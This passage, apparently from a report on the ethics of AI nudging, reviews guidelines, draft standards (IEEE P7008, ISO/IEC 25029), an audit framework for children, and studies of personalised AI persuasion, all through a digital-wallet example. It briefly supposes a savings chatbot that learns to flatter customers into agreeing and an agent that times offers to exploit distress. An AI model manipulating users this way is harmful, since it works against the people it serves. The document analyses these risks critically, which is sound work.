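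Putting the user first is open to dispute. In *Robotic Nudges* (2016), the ethicist Jason Borenstein and the roboticist Ron Arkin ask whether a machine may nudge its owner for someone else's sake. They imagine a companion robot that taps a working parent on the shoulder because a child has been watching television alone for a long time. Another robot smiles when children share their toys and looks disappointed when they don't. A third checks its owner's calendar and suggests volunteering for an adult literacy campaign.

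Borenstein and Arkin use John Rawls's theory of justice to illustrate what a nudging robot might promote. For Rawls, inequalities are just only if they benefit everyone, and the least advantaged in particular. Borenstein and Arkin acknowledge that other moral theories would sometimes call for different behaviour and that the choice of theory matters. They also raise the objection that a machine built to improve people's characters could be tampering with their identity. They do not decide whether that aim is acceptable.

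More practically, Borenstein and Arkin compare three designs. In an "opt in" design, the robot nudges only if its owner chooses this. In an "opt out" design, it nudges until the owner changes the setting, which would reach more people but could leave them feeling controlled by the device. In a "no way out" design, the owner can stop the nudging only by not using the robot. Borenstein and Arkin compare this to speed limiters in some cars, which drivers accept for the good of society. If a wallet that suggests rounding up for charity used this last design, a user could decline each donation but not turn off the requests. Users therefore have much less control under a guideline that lets them decline individual nudges but not turn off nudging altogether.

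The charity feature is also a point of disagreement. Nallur and colleagues require a nudge to benefit the person who receives it, so the feature would fail unless the pleasure of giving counts as a benefit. Borenstein and Arkin consider the feature a legitimate subject for debate, but part of their argument is now dated. They thought designers could control a robot's behaviour more precisely and predictably than one person can control another. That is plausible for a programmed smile but much less so for an agent that learns what to do from its owner's reactions.

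### Opt-in, records and outside approval

*Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), from the engineering association IEEE, goes further on consent. It is a general guide to ethics for autonomous systems, with a few pages on nudging by "affective systems", which detect or simulate emotions. It recommends studying the ethics and likely effects of a nudging system before deployment. It also says users should opt in explicitly, have enough information to recognise different kinds of nudge, and be able to check the facts behind them. The system should log data so that users can find out how, why and by whose decision it nudged them, and the chain of accountability must include people.

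Borenstein and Arkin repeat Thaler and Sunstein's observation that many employees fail to join a pension plan even when joining would bring them free money. People who put off such decisions would probably put off opting in to the reminders too, so an opt-in rule could miss people the reminders would help. The IEEE guide doesn't discuss this problem, but it recognises limits to consent. It asks for extra protection for children and other vulnerable people, where a nudge changes long-term behaviour, and where consent may not be enough to prevent exploitation.

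Potentially the guide's strictest rule is that makers should not collect or share data that could reveal a person's susceptibility to a nudge unless that person opts in. An adaptive wallet produces such data each time a user accepts or ignores a message, so the rule would cover its whole learning process. The guide also recommends that a nudging system be able to tell users apart, including adults from children. This is hard to reconcile with the data rule, because the system can hardly tell users apart without collecting data about them.

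The contributors also suggest permits or other certification, from governments or non-governmental organisations, to help users understand the nudges they receive. They consider deception acceptable in some cases if it benefits the person deceived, as it might in a rescue or in the care of older people. The designer would have to justify the deception, and an external authority, such as a regulator, should certify the reasons. Unlike the internal questionnaires, this gives someone outside the project a say.

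Some of the wording was tougher in an earlier draft, IEEE's 2017 chapter *Affective Computing*. The draft gave commercial nudging as an example of psychological manipulation or exploiting a power imbalance. The 2019 text refers instead to nudges that "enhance consumer acceptance of commercial goals". The draft also required deception to be opt-in and called for makers to collect data on whether nudging infantilises people. The later recommendations on nudging and deception include neither requirement.

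### Chatbots that influence their users

France's digital ethics committee, CNPEN, unanimously adopted *Ethical Issues of Conversational Agents* (2021) after the prime minister had asked for an inquiry into digital ethics. The document classes false or skewed information from a chatbot as direct manipulation and nudging as indirect manipulation, but it does not treat all nudging as wrong.

The committee's example is a chatbot that refuses to order a fast-food meal because the user has not exercised enough. Should it claim that the restaurant has run out of supplies, or explain the medical advice against the meal? A refusal isn't strictly a nudge, since it removes an option, but the example raises a problem that the other proposals hardly address, which is that advice about diet and exercise may be good for most people but wrong for the user who is asking. The committee leaves developers to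 balance the statistically typical user against the actual one, which is a lot to leave to them. In the wallet, "save more" may be sound advice on average but bad advice for someone with an expensive debt.

If a chatbot's intended use includes influencing behaviour, CNPEN says the manufacturer should tell users and get their consent, which they can withdraw at any time. Manufacturers should also try to prevent malicious manipulation, and users should be able to flag unwanted statements so that the developer can change the system. Flagging would give a wallet user who received a midnight offer a direct way to get it corrected, whereas the monthly statement only informs them.

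The committee does not expect information to solve everything, since some people become emotionally involved with a chatbot even though they know it is a machine. Its consent rule also has a gap because it depends on what the manufacturer intends. A company might build a chat assistant to answer questions about savings and reward it for customer satisfaction. If the assistant learned that flattery makes customers agree to its suggestions, the company could say that influence was never part of the intended use. The recommendation on malicious manipulation might not apply either, since nobody meant any harm.

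### Newer proposals

The four questions about relationships come from *I'm Not Like the Others, I'm Your Friend*, a longer chapter by Vivek Nallur and K. Bell. It appeared online in December 2024 in a Cambridge handbook that Yueh-Hsuan Weng and Ugo Pagallo helped edit. The chapter extends the approach to social robots, relates nudging to four values that underpin trust, and gives creators questions to ask before and after they build a system.

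*Cybersecurity behavior change*, by Mersinas, Bada and Furnell, lists privacy alongside autonomy, justice, beneficence and transparency. Nallur and colleagues do not include privacy in their four principles, a surprising omission for agents that depend on personal data.

Sunstein (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI "Choice Engines", which the law might authorise or even require, could greatly improve people's welfare while preserving their autonomy. They would help consumers who lack information or whose biases lead them to make choices that hurt them later. A digital wallet with such an engine might steer a user away from an expensive loan. The argument depends on the engines working for the consumer, so it makes putting the user's interests first more important.

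### Common ground

The five main proposals all place the duties on people. Borenstein and Arkin write that a robot's standard of good behaviour must come from its designer, and CNPEN denies that a machine can be a moral agent. The proposals also treat autonomy as central, but they protect it in different ways, from keeping every option open to asking for consent in advance. All five are advisory and set no penalties for companies that ignore them.

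They also assume that somebody knows before launch what a nudge is for and how it is supposed to work, which suits a letter or a pre-ticked box better than an adaptive agent. Renaud and Zimmermann's checklists are for a designer who already has a nudge to check. Nallur and colleagues ask which bias the nudge targets, the IEEE guide calls for a designer to justify any deception, and CNPEN's consent rule depends on the intended use. The wallet company could have followed most of this advice in good faith and still first learned of the midnight offers from a customer's complaint.

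## Draft technical standards and audits for AI nudging

Under the advisory guidelines, a company mostly judges its own answers. A technical standard can turn similar advice into steps and records that someone else can check. It is a document that sets out a committee's agreed terms, methods or requirements for a product, such as a bicycle helmet, or a process, such as managing risk. Two standards for machines that nudge, IEEE P7008 and ISO/IEC 25029, are in preparation.

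### Why a voluntary standard can matter

The members of the international organisations ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, such as BSI in the United Kingdom and DIN in Germany, which send experts to the drafting committees and vote on the results. CEN and CENELEC do the same work for Europe, and IEEE runs its own working groups. Companies volunteer much of the expertise. The legal scholar Hans-W. Micklitz explains in *The Role of Standards in Future EU Digital Policy Legislation* (2023) that they do so partly because international standards bring economies of scale.

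Following a standard is usually optional, but EU law can make it attractive. Since 1985 the EU has combined binding legal requirements with voluntary standards that supply the technical detail. If the European Commission requests a standard to support a particular law and accepts the result as "harmonised", a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with that law. A company may use its own method instead, but then it has to show that the method is good enough.

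The EU AI Act relies on harmonised standards, but ISO/IEC 25029 does not seem to be one of them. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (December 2025) marks several drafts as part of the Commission's request, but not this one. Following the standard would therefore probably not give the wallet company a legal presumption that it complies with the Act. A bank could still require the wallet to meet the standard before buying it, and an employee who objected to a plan would have something to cite, which Jachimowicz did not have.

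### Nine years of P7008

IEEE authorised P7008 on 15 June 2017. The project request, IEEE's *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* (2017), planned for about 30 active members, a first ballot in December 2018 and submission for final approval in August 2019. IEEE still lists the document as a draft. The chair has since passed from Laurence Devillers to Sean Dougherty, and the description of the standard's scope has changed considerably.

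The 2017 request defined nudges as "overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations" designed to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. This is much broader than Thaler and Sunstein's definition, since it covers both plain requests and deception and doesn't require that any options stay open. But it covers only suggestions that somebody designed to have that influence. The wallet's midnight offers would count, because a sales message is meant to influence people, but nobody designed the timing that made them harmful.

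The current description, IEEE's *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*, covers systems that "adaptively influence behavior by subtle means". *Wanted*, a call for new members from the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, explains that such systems may select whom they nudge, customise the means and learn from how well their nudges work. That is close to a nudging agent, and it covers the midnight timing. But the word "subtle" might exclude an app that openly nags its users, whereas the old description expressly included overt suggestions.

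The purpose has become more practical too. In 2017 the group planned to define the functions of nudges and relate them to benefits such as health and wellbeing, depending on users' culture, in accordance with "worldwide Ethics and Moral theories". The current version sets out processes for design, monitoring and evaluation. Organisations would also have to produce "specific artifacts", meaning documents or other records, as evidence that they had done enough to prevent and reduce harm. IEEE's public summary doesn't list these artifacts. The call for members mentions transparent decision-making, a risk and harm assessment, and an evaluation of the nudges' effects after deployment, so the artifacts could plausibly include records of that work.

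Requiring evidence would improve on the questions from Nallur and colleagues, because an outsider could ask to see the evidence. A risk assessment on file would show that the wallet company had considered customers in distress, but not whether it had done so well.

### ISO/IEC 25029 from proposal to public comment

The other project began in Europe with a proposal to JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI. BSI posted it for comment as *AI-enhanced Nudging*, and the copy at the AI Standards Hub is dated 2022. *AI-enhanced Nudging* argued that AI nudging is hard to regulate through legislation because it works at such a fine level of detail. The EU already had rules on personal data and unfair commercial practices, but nudges were too subtle and widespread for easy enforcement. The new standard would set requirements and provide methods for self-assessment and third-party audits.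 It would also aim to identify an acceptable "residual risk", the risk that remains after a company has taken precautions.

The proposal left out nudges that a person designs and builds into a deterministic interface, one that always responds to the same input in the same way. Responsibility for those is direct, according to the proposal. The standard would therefore cover the agent's messages in the wallet but not the fixed rounding rule. The boundary is easy enough to apply there, but a company could exploit it by letting the agent discover which order of funds sells best, freezing that order for all customers and switching the agent off. The screen would then be deterministic, although a learning system had worked out the design.

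ISO and IEC registered a project for an international standard on AI-enhanced nudging on 20 April 2024, according to Genorma's *Artificial intelligence — AI-enhanced nudging*, and a project to adopt the standard in Europe followed that December. Voting on the committee draft, an early version for the members' experts, closed on 31 October 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute's page of the same name. The members approved it with comments, ETUC reported. The draft became a Draft International Standard in spring 2026. The enquiry, in which national bodies vote on the draft and the public can comment, began on 18 June, according to the Serbian institute. In Germany, DIN took comments on the European version until 3 September and on the ISO text until 7 September.

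The enquiry is the latest stage listed on the public project pages, which don't show the result of the vote. Even if the draft passes the vote, it can still change, because the committee has to address the comments.

The public summaries have also become vaguer since 2022. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI-enhanced nudging* describes a document with definitions, guidelines, requirements, indicators and use cases, but mentions neither third-party audits nor the exclusion of deterministic interfaces. BSI's *Artificial intelligence. AI-enhanced nudging* adds that the document should support the organisations that nudge consumers and workers, as well as groups that protect them. DIN sells the English text of the ISO draft from €76.70, so these groups may have to pay to read it.

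### The process in outline

DIN publishes the draft's table of contents in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The chapter on process starts with a description of the AI system, its scope and its goals. It then covers ethical design, a process for detecting nudges, and choice architecture. Detecting nudges after describing the system makes sense when its makers may not know every nudge it delivers.

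The following clauses deal with risk, starting with multidisciplinary risk identification, an analysis of "information dimensions", and ethical foresight analysis. The next clause covers declaring AI-enhanced nudges and planning for them. It is followed by the ethics risk assessment, which has an "ethical neutrality threshold", then the components of the assessment and a declaration of ethical neutrality. The chapter ends with monitoring and mitigation strategies. The titles show the order of topics, but not what a company would have to do under any of them, who would receive the neutrality declaration, or whether anyone outside the company would check it.

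About 13 of the draft's 50 or so pages are an annex of use cases, which illustrate the rules without adding any. Most of the captions describe ordinary web and app screens for managing a subscription, donating to charity, choosing privacy settings, deleting an account, or looking at products that "you might also like". Others concern coupons and prices that depend on the customer's device. Those change what people pay, so they may not be nudges under Sunstein's definition. None of the captions mentions a chatbot or voice assistant.

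Another IEEE document, *Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (IEEE 7014.1), comes closer to covering conversation. The 55-page document was published on 12 June 2026. Emulated empathy means that a system behaves as if it understood or shared a person's feelings. The document recommends ethical practices for general-purpose AI that companies market as companions, personal AI, co-pilots, agents or assistants. It extends IEEE 7014, which gives broader principles for all kinds of AI. IEEE sells the text for $84, and the free abstract describes the scope but doesn't list the recommendations.

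That scope would cover the wallet's chat assistant if it said it was sorry to hear about a bad month and then suggested a fund. But the abstract defines the products by their marketing, so it is unclear whether the recommendations would apply if a bank gave its customer-service bot the same sympathetic manner but never called it a partner or assistant.

### An audit for children's games and feeds

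The fullest public example of an audit for AI nudging is *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* (2023), which is free to read. The philosopher Marianna Ganapini and the AI ethicist Enrico Panai wrote it for social media and video games. They distinguish two kinds of system. One arranges ready-made nudges into a sequence for each user, as when a game picks from 20 messages written by its designers. The other generates its own nudges, as when a game writes the messages itself.

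AI audits usually follow the stages of a system's development. Ganapini and Panai think this overlooks the setting in which harm occurs, so they start from a "moral situation", an idea from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Suppose a game offers a 12-year-old a discount on a sword just after a defeat. The game's AI is the agent, the child is the receiver, and the offer is the action, or "information process", that connects them. The agent and the receiver each have a "shell", a partial picture of the world. For instance, the AI has data on earlier purchases, while the child may not realise that the sword costs real money. The framework also includes the facts the agent has about the situation, the situation as a whole, and the wider world of information around it.

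Auditors then examine the company's oversight, the agent, the receiver and the information process. This works better than inspecting the software alone, because the same sword offer is riskier for a child than for an adult.

Ganapini and Panai list five risk factors for social media. The system is complex, the company cannot fully control what happens on the platform, and it detects anomalies slowly. Young users may also have limited understanding and limited self-control. They argue that AI nudging makes these existing risks worse, though it isn't harmful in itself. For example, when every child sees a different feed, a company finds it harder to notice that one feed has become abnormal. Ganapini and Panai cite research linking social media to poor sleep and mental health problems, but did not measure how much nudging adds to either.

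The audit has 20 groups of questions, most with a note on the evidence an auditor should look for, such as a public document, an internal manual or a physical test. Several questions suit nudging agents better than the earlier checklists do. An auditor would ask whether the company has a catalogue of designed nudges, whether an AI system arranges them for each child or develops new ones on the fly, and whether anyone has looked for unintentional nudges. If the system writes its own messages, the auditor asks whether they are approved before they go out and checked afterwards. A similar review of a sample of the wallet's messages might have found the midnight offers before a customer complained.

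Other questions are mainly about paperwork. When auditors review a company's records of ethical decisions, they judge the quality of the reasons "not ethically but procedurally". The company could therefore pass that item with a well-documented bad decision, although a later question covers whether its nudges favour the child's best interests.

Ganapini and Panai's audit has no pass mark. They say that they offer no definitive answers to the criteria and no way to rate companies' risk, and that their definitions may seem arbitrary. Two auditors could therefore ask the same games company every question and reach opposite conclusions. The framework was untested when they published it, and they call for testing before anyone uses it operationally. The audit also calls for checks on users' ages, language abilities and membership of protected groups, which means collecting sensitive data about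 children. Ganapini and Panai recognise this trade-off and leave it to the company's ethics committee.

This framework has clear links to the ISO project. Ganapini and Panai thank Devillers, the first chair of P7008, for sharing part of their work with the JTC 21 working group that handles AI nudging. Panai was co-convenor for the topic there, and StandICT.eu, an EU programme that supports standards experts, also mentions the ISO working group responsible for 25029 in its profile *Enrico Panai*. The vocabulary also overlaps, as the ISO draft has clauses on ethical neutrality and on nudges as a kind of informational interference. Some influence seems likely, but none of the public documents credits the framework as a source for the draft, and the similar wording could have come from the committee's own discussions.

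### Neutral compared with what?

Ganapini and Panai want an audited system to stay in a state of "moral neutrality". They argue that a nudge has no moral value on its own and acquires it through the people, systems and surroundings involved. They also avoid committing to a single ethical theory, so that companies can use the audit under different laws and in different cultures. This approach would suit an international committee, because its members could agree on a procedure without first agreeing on an ethical theory.

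They also describe nudges as mechanisms of "decision-making deformation". The term is misleading because choices have no original form to deform. The wallet, for example, has to list some fund first, as Sunstein's argument about choice architecture implies.

Alphabetical order is arguably neutral, because the company didn't pick it to benefit anyone. It still sends extra customers to funds whose names begin with A, and if the cheapest fund is called Zenith, many customers will pay higher fees. The company could instead use its previous product as the baseline, which would be easy to measure. But if the old screen hid the cancel button, an agent that hid it equally well would count as neutral. A more attractive baseline is what a user would choose after careful thought, as in Koralus's proposal, but that is much harder to observe and depends on a contestable view of what makes a choice good.

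Adding up gains and losses doesn't avoid the problem. If the agent saved one customer €500 and cost another €500, its average effect would be zero, but the second customer would still be worse off.

In practice, Ganapini and Panai rely on values that are not neutral. They recommend spending limits and healthy defaults in games, and they judge nudges by the best interests of the child, citing the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. A default that ends the game at bedtime, for example, favours sleep over play, and most parents would approve because they value sleep. Ganapini and Panai describe risk mitigation as removing whatever leads away from "moral neutrality or goodness", but what is neutral and what is good can be quite different.

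A more workable reading is that a system is neutral once its ethical risks are low enough to accept, which resembles the "residual risk" in the 2022 proposal. This reading explains why there is a threshold, but somebody still has to decide what is acceptable, and for whom. The ISO draft's clause on the threshold takes up less than a page, and its title doesn't indicate a baseline. The draft also has a figure on different perspectives on the same choice architecture, so the drafters have at least considered that people may see the same screen differently.

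A standard could deal with much of this by requiring companies to state their baseline and report how the agent compares with it. The wallet company could show some users the funds in random order, then compare their fees, savings and overdrafts with other users' after a year, reporting results for people on low incomes separately. A random order is no more moral than any other, but the comparison would show which way the agent pushes people and who loses money as a result. "Neutrality" would be a poor name for such a report, because a customer who saw a declaration of ethical neutrality beside a fund that pays the company commission might take it for a promise of impartial advice.

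### Who should draw the line

How much influence is acceptable is a political and moral question as well as a technical one, and consumer groups object to leaving such questions to standards committees. Micklitz wrote the 2023 report for two of these groups, ANEC and BEUC. Micklitz writes that EU law has long justified its treatment of standards by separating law from technical matters, and that consumer advocates have disputed for just as long that the two can be clearly separated. A threshold of ethical neutrality illustrates their point, because it looks like a measurement but contains a value judgement.

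Micklitz also criticises how the committees work. Consumer groups and other outside organisations can argue their case but have no right to have it reflected in the text. Micklitz estimates that developing one standard costs about €1 million. Companies can expect a commercial return on their share of the work, but the outside groups need EU funding to take part. The standards bodies are private, and CEN and CENELEC depend on income from copyright.

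These groups can take part in the committees. According to ETUC, about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, including representatives of consumers, trade unions and the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online. During an enquiry, anyone in a member country can comment without joining a standards body. But drafts are confidential while the committee is working on them, so an outsider's first chance to object usually comes after most of the text is written.

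Defenders of standards say that voluntary rules are quicker and more practical than regulation. France's national strategy, *Stratégie française de normalisation 2025-2030* (2026), makes this case and adds that standards stay closer to economic realities because companies, experts and other interested parties develop them together. International standards bodies also accept that ethics belongs in their work. ITPro's *Technical standards bodies hope to deliver AI success with ethical development practices* reports that ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union issued a Seoul Statement with four principles for AI standards.

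The two nudging projects are poor evidence that standards can be written quickly, since P7008 is in its tenth year and 25029 was first proposed four years ago. The argument from expertise is stronger. Commission representatives told the Copenhagen meeting that the AI Act's standards were delayed largely because of a shortage of technical experts. Micklitz's report also assumes that there is no viable alternative to technical standards and that writing them requires the AI industry's knowledge. The criticism is therefore mainly about who else takes part in writing the standards and what the committees may decide.

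Pressure for more openness has grown since that report. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about the Commission's handling of harmonised AI standards. In a letter to the Commission's president, the Ombudsman acknowledged the Commission's constructive engagement and said its replies had clarified several aspects of its role. On 27 November 2026, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, the Ombudsman still asked the Commission to be more transparent. The request concerns standards that support the AI Act, so it may not apply to 25029.

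Better committees would not guarantee good audits. Micklitz cites the French company PIP, which sold hundreds of thousands of unapproved breast implants between 2001 and 2010 even though European product rules provided for third-party certification. Nudging agents would be harder to audit than implants in one respect, because they keep learning after inspection. Micklitz's interviewees, many of them engineers and computer scientists, also doubted that anyone could usefully define the use cases of a general AI system in advance, which is a problem for a standard explained through a dozen screens.

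Micklitz proposes "red lines on standardisability", limits on what standards may settle. Under such limits, a standards committee could specify how the wallet company records its messages and tests them for harm to customers in debt, but a legislature would decide whether a company may offer investments to people on the night they have lost money gambling.

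## Personal data and tailoring: fitting the nudge to the person

The midnight offers depended on data about the user's betting payments and buying habits. The wallet's agent could have used the same data to hold back every offer until the morning.

### From data to a choice of nudge

A nudging agent has direct access to some facts about a user, such as past choices, account balances and the hours when they open messages. It can infer others. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which computers inferred personal attributes from Facebook likes, social media posts and the pictures people liked on Flickr. The wallet agent could infer money trouble from a first payment to a payday lender and shrinking grocery bills, even if the user never mentioned it. A user who accepts the suggested amount nine times out of ten probably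 tends to stick with defaults.

People also tell chatbots things that no payment record would show, such as a coming divorce or a fear of losing their job. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) suggests that a system could use earlier dialogue to detect when someone is especially susceptible to bias, and so help them decide better. The same information would also be useful to a salesperson.

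People may also reveal more to an agent that remembers past conversations. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a summary of a long questionnaire, and a control group's received neither. The number of personal details people revealed rose over the five days in every group, and it rose faster in the group whose chatbot received conversation summaries. The difference was small and came from an exploratory analysis. People's own ratings of how much they had revealed did not differ between the groups, so those who revealed more may not have noticed it.

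One of the two main ways to turn such data into a nudge is to put a written profile of the person into a language model's instructions. Akbulut and colleagues did this with the questionnaire, using another AI model to turn scores into phrases such as "likes mental challenges". The wallet's profile might read "paid on the 28th, often overdrawn by the 20th, planning a wedding", and the model would use it to write its next message.

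The other way is statistical. The agent estimates how likely the user is to respond to each available nudge and picks the one with the highest expected reward. If it estimates that a user has a 6% chance of making a deposit after a plain reminder, 9% after a comparison with other savers and 14% after a message about what they stand to lose, it sends the message about loss.

### Goals, tastes and weaknesses

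The wallet can use the same payment history to tailor a nudge to a user's goals, tastes or weaknesses. Suppose the history shows that a user spends most of each salary on the weekend after payday. If the user has said they want to buy a flat, the wallet could tailor the nudge to that goal by offering to move money into savings on payday. It could tailor the nudge to the user's tastes by sending the offer as a short message with a chart, because the user tends to open those. Or it could tailor the nudge to a weakness by waiting until the account is nearly empty and then advertising a loan.

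Tailoring to a weakness is not always wrong. A reminder for someone who forgets bills compensates for the weakness, whereas the loan offer exploits it. *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging* (Ganapini, Fabiano and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that chooses when to show people its recommendation. When the AI is highly confident and has a better record than people on that type of decision, it shows the recommendation at once, so that the person anchors on it. Otherwise it gives the person time to decide first, or asks whether they want a recommendation at all. The system uses the anchoring bias to improve the decision. A shop could use the same design to sell, by showing its recommendation first to the customers who are worst at comparing prices.

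Tastes are harder to classify. The wallet's records may show that a user responds best to messages at 11 p.m., but not whether the user likes to deal with their finances then or is too tired to think.

### How much tailoring adds

The best-known figure comes from Salvi and colleagues, who had 900 people in the United States hold short online debates against either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Each participant argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent afterwards were 81.2% higher than when the opponent was a person who didn't have it.

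This figure compares an AI that had personal data with a human who had none, so it doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring, though it is often misread that way. Isolating that effect requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. The original article also reported a statistically significant difference between those two, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that result because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 48.7% higher odds, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. The experiment is therefore compatible with either no benefit from tailoring or a large one, and the 150 people who debated each version of GPT-4 were too few to show which.

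*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026) repeats the misreading after it was corrected, citing the 81.2% figure as evidence of a consensus that personalisation is decisive. Its experiment therefore tailored every persuasive argument, so it can't show what tailoring added.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a far larger study, found that tailoring had a small effect. In it, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers tried three ways of tailoring. One added a person's starting opinion and written reasons to the model's instructions. Another trained the model on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political facts. In the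 third, a separate model used all of this data to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. On average, tailoring moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. By comparison, telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a plain instruction to be persuasive.

This is the best estimate available for political arguments, and it means that most of the models' influence did not depend on knowing whom they were talking to. The models still moved opinions by about nine points on average, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI now does better than professional canvassers.

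Experiments from 2026 gave mixed results on tailoring. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people six charity appeals and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. Some appeals were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a different sort of reader. In the first experiment, with 658 people, the appeals tailored to the reader raised no more than the generic ones. In the second, with 642, each appeal tailored to the reader received 13.7% of the bonus on average and each generic one 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. The second experiment reused the AI-written appeals but replaced the human-written ones, which may partly explain why the results differed.

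Akbulut and colleagues found that neither personalised chatbot made people feel closer to it or accept more impossible suggestions than the control did. After the first conversation, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice. The chatbot with a memory had nothing stored at that point, so the instruction to personalise, rather than the data, may have put people off.

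*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is the smallest of these studies but has the most striking result, and it is the only one that tested tailoring to how a person feels at that moment. In it, 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset while a chatbot argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size, either secretly or openly, with instructions to infer their state and adapt to it. While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. Over the whole study, opinions moved towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without. With 24 participants, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

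### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is that age, gender and party are weak predictors of which argument will move a particular person. Personality may be a better one. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports that political ads matched to a reader's personality kept their advantage even when a pop-up warned about the targeting. But better data may not be enough, since Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models people's own reasons for their opinions, and this made the models only slightly more persuasive.

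How much tailoring seems to help depends just as much on what the tailored message is compared with. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no advantage for accurately targeted messages over the best untargeted one. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A strong generic message leaves less room for improvement. Tailoring looks better when compared with a message meant for somebody else, because a poor match can make a message less persuasive. In both of Caffier and colleagues' experiments, people rated AI-written appeals for the wrong sort of reader as less persuasive than generic ones.

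Researchers also measure different outcomes. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported clear gains from matching messages to psychological profiles in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. Their studies had 1,788 participants in total, but relied on measures such as how persuasive people found a message and how much they said they would pay. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) warn in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* that such ratings may overstate persuasion, because people give socially desirable answers or imagine a situation instead of facing it. Their pooled analysis can't resolve the dispute, since only one of its 12 estimates involved personalisation.

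In Wei and colleagues' study, the chatbot that received the sensor data also received extra instructions, which further complicates the comparison. It asked fewer questions and made more statements, and that change of style might have persuaded people by itself.

None of these experiments closely resembles the wallet. They mostly tested what an AI said, whereas a nudging agent also chooses defaults, order and timing. They lasted minutes or days, so no agent spent months learning from one person's responses. The results are good reason to doubt that a few demographic facts give an AI great power over people's opinions, but they are much weaker evidence about an agent that has monitored someone's bank account for a year.

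### Serving people's own ends

A small average effect can still matter if tailoring changes whom a nudge helps. Philosophers call it "means paternalism" to help people achieve goals they already have, rather than choosing goals for them. Calboli and Engelen (2025), in *AI-enhanced nudging in public policy*, argue that AI could make nudges more means-paternalist and so more respectful of people's ends. AI might help identify what each person prefers and match the technique to the person, since different techniques work on different people.

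In a workplace, for example, a tailored system could suggest a pension to one employee and paying off a credit card to another. It could also send the first employee a reminder and give the second a sensible default, if that helps each of them follow through.

Calboli and Engelen predict that AI-enhanced nudges will be less effective in public policy than in the private sector, and that the risks will have graver consequences. This seems plausible, because a shop can learn from thousands of purchases a day, while a pension authority may see one decision per person in ten years, and a mistake could cost someone much of their retirement income.

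The main objection to tailoring is that estimates of which techniques work on whom also show how each person can be exploited. If the wallet's data show that a user acts on messages about loss, it can send such messages to prevent an overdraft or to sell insurance. Calboli and Engelen acknowledge the danger from private companies and propose ways for consumers and regulators to protect people's autonomy.

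A less obvious problem is inferring what people want from what they do. Someone who orders takeaway every Friday may love it or may regret it every Saturday, and the payments look identical in both cases. An agent that treats past choices as goals will help people repeat their lapses. Asking people what they want is slower and less complete, but it lets them state a goal that their behaviour contradicts. The wallet could keep stated goals separate from inferred ones and follow the stated goal whenever they conflict.

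### When the average hides the losers

Suppose the company launches the wallet in Britain and tests a nudge towards larger automatic transfers. The nudge leaves 80% of users £2 better off, but the other 20% lose £5 each because the transfers trigger overdraft fees. Among 100 users, the gains total £160 and the losses £100. That is a net gain of £60, or £0.60 per user, even though a fifth of the users are worse off.

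Nallur and colleagues require a nudge to bring the person a distinct and measurable benefit. Read strictly, the rule requires a benefit for each individual, and this nudge breaks it in 20 of every 100 cases. But the company can't observe the same user both with and without the nudge. It can measure the average difference between users who got the nudge and similar users who didn't. That average is a gain of £0.60, so in practice the nudge passes.

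Breaking the result down by age or sex might not reveal the loss. If a fifth of the men and a fifth of the women lose money, both groups still gain £0.60 on average. The loss appears only when the company groups users by financial circumstances, for example by looking at those with less than £50 left on the day before payday. A fairness rule therefore has to specify which groups the company must examine, and include groups defined by circumstances as well as the usual demographic ones.

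It also needs a limit. Lades and Delaney's checklist includes a question about unwanted shifts in gains and losses, and Nallur and colleagues hold people answerable for unfair outcomes, but neither gives a number at which a company must stop. A rule could require that if any examined group loses money on average, the company must withdraw the nudge, exclude that group or compensate it. The limit should probably depend on who loses, since £5 matters more to someone already overdrawn than £2 does to someone with savings.

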